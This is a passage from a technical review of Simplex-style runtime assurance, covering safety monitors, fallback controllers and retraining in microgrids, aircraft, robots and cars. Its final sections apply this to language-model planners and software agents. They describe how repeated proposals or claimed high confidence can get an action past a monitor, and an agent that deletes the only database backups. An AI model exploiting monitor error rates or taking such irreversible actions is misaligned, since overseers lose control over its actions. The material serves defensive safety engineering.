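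ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h⁽¹⁾η + h⁽²⁾η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

They used n = 4. The error is at most λ(u), the largest value that |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! takes anywhere in a box of admissible states, which has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. This bound holds only while the plant is inside the box, so a second check shrinks the box by the furthest each variable could move in one step. The baseline controller takes over if

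ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x is outside the shrunken box.

The decision module only has to evaluate polynomials while the plant is running, and the certificates had between 41 and 92 terms.

The published proof that this test is safe has a gap. It uses ĥ − λ as a lower limit on h throughout the time step, but ĥ predicts h only at the end of the step. In principle, h could drop below zero and recover within the 3.2-millisecond step. Taking the minimum of the Taylor polynomial over the whole step would close the gap.

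The rule for returning control also provides no guarantee. It requires h to be at least m steps from zero at its current rate of change, and the plant to be inside the box by at least m steps' movement. Damare and colleagues call this a heuristic that does not affect safety. But their decision module, like the original one, does not run the forward test on the network's first action after a return, and the current rate of change reflects the baseline controller's action. They note that using the largest possible rate of change would rule out an early forward switch but would leave the baseline controller in charge for longer.

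To check that the forward test did not intervene too soon, the researchers connected a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the decision module switched after 127.4 steps on average. Without the switch, the voltage passed the limit after 130.2 steps on average, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, later. In the conference version of the paper, Damare and colleagues repeated the test with a neural network as the barrier certificate, which they had verified with an optimisation program, and the margin shrank to about two steps.

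Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, criticise a barrier-based Simplex design that closely resembles this one. They say it handles only box-shaped constraints and is excessively conservative because it sets its margins from extreme values over the entire admissible set. The three-step margin suggests that this conservatism had little effect here. But the microgrid's equations are linear in the state, so its rates of change probably vary little across the box. The conservatism may matter more for a plant whose behaviour differs sharply from one state to another.

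### Retraining the microgrid controller

The microgrid network never triggered a forward switch in the 100 ordinary runs for each configuration, so those runs produced no data for retraining it. Damare and colleagues therefore used adversarial inputs, which are states chosen to make a network fail even though it behaves well in very similar states. From 100,000 starting states, they obtained eight such inputs for the first configuration, six for the second and five for the third. Every one led to a voltage violation when the network acted alone, but the decision module prevented all of these violations.

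They ran the network from each of these states in turn, retrained it while the baseline controller acted, and carried the updated network over to the next state. The table shows the total number of retraining steps. A larger m delays the return of control to the network, which leaves more time for retraining.

| Configuration | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the grid | 56 | 88 | 128 |
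| Solar and diesel | 42 | 78 | 102 |
| Solar, diesel and battery | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Did any of the adversarial states still cause violations? | yes, some | no | no |

With m = 3 or 4, the retrained networks handled all the states on which they had previously failed. They also reached the target voltage a little faster from ordinary starting states, in 60 milliseconds instead of 68 in the first configuration and 70 instead of 81 in the third. The test of earlier failures used the same five to eight states as the retraining, so it shows only that the networks stopped repeating known mistakes. Damare and colleagues do not report searching for new adversarial inputs against the retrained networks.

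*Neural Simplex Architecture* compares two ways of collecting samples while the baseline controller acts: shadow mode, and storing the baseline controller's action with the state that actually followed. It reports comparable benefits, without separate figures, and prefers the second method because it needs no simulation or model of the plant. In the pendulum experiment, networks trained on replacement actions failed every time. The difference is that the microgrid module also stored the network's rejected action with a penalty of 1,000, so the network still received evidence about what to avoid.

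On a laptop, retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the condition for returning control became true, which is less than a tenth of a control step. The neural network ran on an off-campus computer, and the 4.34-millisecond communication round trip delayed each action by one step. Such a delay reduces performance but does not undermine the safety check, as long as the decision module tests a late action against the current state.

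The certificate came from a simplified mathematical model, while the tests ran on RTDS, a detailed power-system simulator used in industry. Average voltages in the model and the simulator differed by 0.04% to 0.12%, depending on the configuration. This difference is small compared with the 3% limit, but the proof assumed an exact model. Damare and colleagues addressed this in a November 2024 revision, published in the journal IEEE Access as *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025). The revised method accepts an approximate model with a known error bound. It also covers hybrid systems, whose equations change between modes, such as a battery that switches from charging to discharging. The earlier experiments had kept the battery in one mode throughout. In new simulations based on a real microgrid, the decision module still switched,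 on average, only a few control steps before a violation. The voltage stayed safe under adversarial inputs even when the module had only the approximate model.

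## What does the safety guarantee depend on, and what have later designs changed?

NSA's guarantee holds for any neural network, but it requires a verified baseline controller with a known recoverable region, an accurate plant model, correct knowledge of the plant's state, and a definition of "unsafe" that covers every harm that matters. Later designs have relaxed the first three requirements, but they usually need more computation or a new assumption.

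### When there is no verified fallback

If a plant's equations and safety limits are linear, an engineer can compute a baseline controller and its region by solving a standard optimisation problem. No such general method exists for nonlinear plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller in advance, and instead uses a decision module that checks the controller's plans while the plant is running. Smolka and Stoller, who helped design NSA, also worked on this paper.

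The module always stores a plan, a finite list of commands whose last command can repeat forever. A plan is permanently safe if following it keeps the plant out of unsafe states at every future step, under any disturbance within the modelled range. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the plant to safety.
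3. The decision module checks the plan by simulation. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the module keeps the old plan.
4. The plant receives the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the last one left.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the initial plan is permanently safe and the module accepts only permanently safe plans, the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers output. After the plant carries out the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, so the module always has a safe command to send. The design also checks every command the same way, whereas in NSA the network's first action after regaining control reaches the plant unchecked. It needs no separate rule for returning control.

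The designer still has to find plans that are safe forever. A car can pull over and stop, while fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, can circle without crossing each other's paths. In the main case study, simulated F-16s start at points around a circle and fly towards its centre. The baseline controller consists of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The decision module accepts a plan only if it keeps the aircraft at least 1,500 feet from each other and ends with all of them flying nearly level and moving apart.

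| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft the networks alone were safe but made large detours, which the decision module avoided by overriding commands only when necessary.

The checking takes a lot of computation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulates 15 aircraft in turn, it can look only about seven seconds ahead in that time, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the answer is late, the module continues with the stored plan, which keeps the aircraft safe but slows their progress. The F-16 check also assumes no disturbances. To allow for them, the module would have to compute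 every state the aircraft could reach. This computation took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with linear motion, but Mehmood and colleagues describe it as intractable for large nonlinear systems.

Adding NSA's retraining to this design could also teach the network to avoid good actions. The module may reject a harmless command because the baseline controller failed to find a safe plan for it, and retraining would then penalize the network for that command.

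### Building larger safe regions

In October 2026, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues presented a design that does the heavy computation in advance and leaves only a quick lookup for runtime (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). They tested it on a wheeled robot that has to stay within 1 m of a path. They first find a small ellipsoid of states in which the fallback controller is certain to stabilise the robot. Then they divide the remaining states into cells and compute where the fallback controller could take the robot from each one. A cell counts as safe if every possible trajectory from it stays within 1 m of the path and enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds.

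They repeat this for many narrow ranges of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. On the road, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the states that are safe for the relevant ranges. These states form a region at least as large as one that has to be safe for every possible bend. The module can also hold several fallback controllers, and it allows an action if any of them could recover from the resulting state.

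In 4,000 simulated runs with the steering deliberately reversed, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With two fallback controllers, the module let it drift 0.44 m on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each one alone, so the second fallback brought only a modest gain. On the physical robot, a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, within a 50 ms control period.

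### When the plant differs from its model

Those simulations used the same equations as the safety analysis, which leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. On the physical robot, the one-step check failed badly. Jäger and colleagues then extended the check to test whether a fallback could still recover if the proposed action continued for longer. The table totals their results on circular tracks across three curvatures and three fallbacks.

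| Look-ahead | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A look-ahead of half a second was enough in Gazebo, a simulator with more realistic physics, but not always on the real robot. The longer look-ahead is a margin found by trial, without a proof that it is enough. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot also completed three runs on an urban track while controlled by a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and stayed within 0.41 m of the path.

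These results matter for NSA because its forward test can also depend on a single simulated step. Phan and colleagues left inaccurate models to future work. The revised microgrid method allows for model error, but someone must first establish a bound on that error.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, letting the network learn from the real plant with the baseline controller as its teacher. The baseline controller recalculates its control law as the plant moves. It linearises the physics at the current state and solves for a law that pulls the plant towards an aim point nearer the centre of the safe region. The calculation takes 10 to 40 milliseconds and runs in parallel with the network, so a law is ready when the plant gets too close to the region's edge.

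The proof allows for an unknown error in the model, as long as the error does not change too quickly between states. Under a suitable measure of distance, the squared change in the error may be at most κ times the squared change in the state. The designer must supply κ, and the proof's conditions can hold only if κ is below 1. The guarantee therefore covers only errors within this limit, although Cao and colleagues present the design as a way to tolerate "unknown unknowns".

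The printed theorem also needs the assumption that a plant already at the aim point would stay there with no control input. Otherwise the theorem's conclusion, that every step brings the plant closer to the aim point by at least a fixed factor, cannot be true. The limit on κ does not ensure that this assumption holds. For example, if the aim point is a pole leaning to one side, the pole would fall further with no control input.

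When the baseline controller takes over, the training data records its action instead of the network's, along with the state the real plant then reached. Training on replacement actions failed completely in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment. The reward may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues reward the network for moving towards the centre of the safe region, so the reward favours staying safe whichever controller produced the data.

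Cao and colleagues tested the design on a real four-legged robot. The network had trained in a simulator at a walking speed of 0.6 m/s and then had to make the robot walk at 0.35 m/s on a real floor. Without a fallback, the network broke the safety limits on the robot's height, speed and heading, even after learning on the robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds. With the fallback, the robot stayed within the limits from the first episode. After 20 episodes, they turned the baseline controller off, and the network kept the robot safe. They report selected trajectories and videos from one robot, but no count of violations over many trials.

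Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) make the same criticism more directly in *Real-DRL*, a successor to NSA. They argue that NSA and similar designs assume a fallback with assured safety, and that this assumption becomes doubtful when the real environment differs greatly from the model. Their network can learn from scratch on the real plant. It keeps its own experience and the baseline controller's in separate pools, and draws more from the baseline controller's pool as the plant nears the safety limit, to make up for the rarity of dangerous situations in ordinary operation. In their example, when the plant is halfway to the limit on their safety measure, each update uses three samples from the baseline controller and two from the network. The switching test uses only the state, like the crudest of NSA's three tests, and so depends on a wide enough buffer. Mao and colleagues tested the design on a real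 four-legged robot as well as in simulation. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applies the same teaching scheme to a robot that walks from flat ground onto uneven terrain.

### When the monitor cannot see the state

Even a perfect model gives wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a guarantee survives both uncertain observations and the replacement or retraining of the controller. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. Its guarantee has three conditions:

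- the monitor certifies a whole set of actions as recoverable, and limits the probability that the set contains even one unrecoverable action;
- the controller's action reaches the plant only if it is in that set, and otherwise the fallback takes over;
- engineers have established at design time that the fallback works.

Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation over the whole run is at most

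Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the monitor's range of possible states ever excludes the true state, εₜ is the probability that the monitor computes the set incorrectly at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the design-time proof. The bound holds even if an adversary who knows the true state chooses the actions, so it also holds for a network that changes through retraining. In classical Simplex, the monitor has the exact state and applies a fixed rule, so Γ and every εₜ are zero.

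The first condition is strict because small error rates compound. Suppose a monitor tests each action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unrecoverable actions. If a planner keeps proposing unrecoverable actions until one passes, the probability that one is accepted within k independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Errors in state estimates compound in a similar way. If each of the rover's 36 state variables had its own 95% interval, with independent errors, all 36 intervals would be correct only 16% of the time.

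Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can do. Take an action that is recoverable in state x but not in state x′. Let α be the monitor's risk of certifying an unrecoverable action in x′, and β the probability that it wrongly withholds this action in x. Let δ measure how different the two states look to the monitor, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

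If the states look identical and the monitor may take only a 1% risk, it must withhold the action in x at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.3, the minimum is 69%. The system can remain safe by using actions that are recoverable in both states, or by switching to the fallback, provided the fallback also works in both.

Engineers often use machine learning to interpret camera or lidar data, which puts an unverified component between the plant and the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a rule for when a monitor may rely on such a component. Its monitor for self-driving cars uses a verified lidar method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a height that depends on the obstacle's distance. An earlier version could brake for obstacles in neighbouring lanes because it had no lane data. The new version takes lane boundaries from the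 neural network. Bansal and colleagues allow this because, in their diagram of the system, lane detection and the network's obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They forbid the monitor to use any output that feeds the network's obstacle detector, since a single fault could then disable both the detector and the monitor.

They simulated a car whose network had missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, and both versions of the monitor prevented every crash. When it was in a neighbouring lane, the share of runs in which the car finished its route rose from 10% to 70%. In a separate test, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planner and let it try again, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. Retrying is safe here as long as the check never accepts an unsafe action.

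The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The formulas given by Bansal and colleagues show a higher risk of failure than in the earlier version when lane and obstacle detection fail together. They nevertheless argue that relying on lane detection adds no new weakness, because a car that cannot detect its lane is unsafe anyway. Their definition of independence allows such joint failures, since two functions count as independent even if they process the same sensor data. In the tests, a single neural network handled both lane and obstacle detection.

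### Could retraining exploit the monitor's errors?

NSA's retraining penalises only actions that the forward test rejects. If the test accepts an unsafe action, that action earns the normal reward, and training will favour it if it also saves time. None of these studies reports this effect, but it follows from the reward rule.

Suppose the rover drives on loose gravel, where it can brake at only 0.7 m/s² instead of the 1.6 in the model. At full speed it needs 0.457 m to stop, but the test still allows it to come within 0.41 m of an obstacle. A network that keeps well away from obstacles will seldom get that close. Retraining rewards shorter trips, so it may teach the network to pass obstacles as closely as the test allows, which would make the existing model error more likely to cause a collision. Shadow mode would not reveal the problem, because the simulated next state and the penalty both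 come from the same faulty model. Data from the real plant, as in the design of Cao and colleagues, could reveal it, but only in situations the plant has encountered.

A monitor's error rate on one network's proposals does not carry over to a retrained network. The remedy, from Wan and colleagues, is to limit the probability that the certified set contains any unrecoverable action, because that limit still holds after retraining.

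### Harms outside the safety property

A monitor protects only against the states its designers listed as unsafe. The artificial pancreas has no guarantee against high blood sugar, because its fallback can only turn the insulin off. Adding that guarantee would require a fallback that can deliver insulin, and the recoverable region would shrink to the states from which the fallback could keep blood sugar within both the upper and lower limits.

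Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested how much a monitor can miss when its safety property is incomplete. They gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its travel budget without necessarily hitting anything. Over 108 runs, a Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs and entered restricted areas in 31%, the same as with no monitor. When they added the mission rules to a monitor that predicts the results of each command, the car completed its mission in 73% of runs but still entered restricted areas in 15%. The fallback may account for some of the remaining failures, because it follows the lane and slows down, which helps avoid a collision but does not take the car to a checkpoint it would otherwise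 miss.

### Language-model planners and software agents

Wan and colleagues name language-model planners among the controllers their theorem covers. The warning about repeated proposals applies especially to these planners, because developers often let them try again or choose the best of several answers. Wan and colleagues also warn against waiving the check when the planner reports high confidence, because the planner could then bypass the monitor at any time.

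To check a plan, a monitor needs a description of the world in which the plan's consequences are well defined. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose having language and vision models build an explicit model of objects, positions and constraints instead of controlling a machine directly. A Simplex layer with a verified safe controller would then supervise the system in operation. The paper is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor errors and unfamiliar situations will still affect the explicit model.

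For software agents, such a model is harder to write down. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space on a database server, misreads the name of a folder called "active", and deletes the only usable backups. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls let it through. He and Yu have several different language models vote on each proposed change before a gate carries it out. On held-out cases from a set of 500 scenarios, this cut the approval of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3%, and added 1.5 to 4 seconds per decision. He and Yu developed the system themselves, and they do not claim to prove that an approved change is safe. At a 0.3% error rate, an agent that could submit 100 independent variants of an unsafe change would have a 26% chance of getting at least one approved.

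Deleting the backups fits NSA's definition of an unrecoverable action. The database keeps running after the deletion, so a monitor that checked only for immediate damage would detect no problem, but no fallback could restore the data if the disk then failed. To reject the command for the right reason, the monitor would need a model of how future recovery depends on the backups. It would also need a safe alternative, because refusing the command saves the backups but leaves the disk that prompted it 95% full, and the disk may continue to fill.
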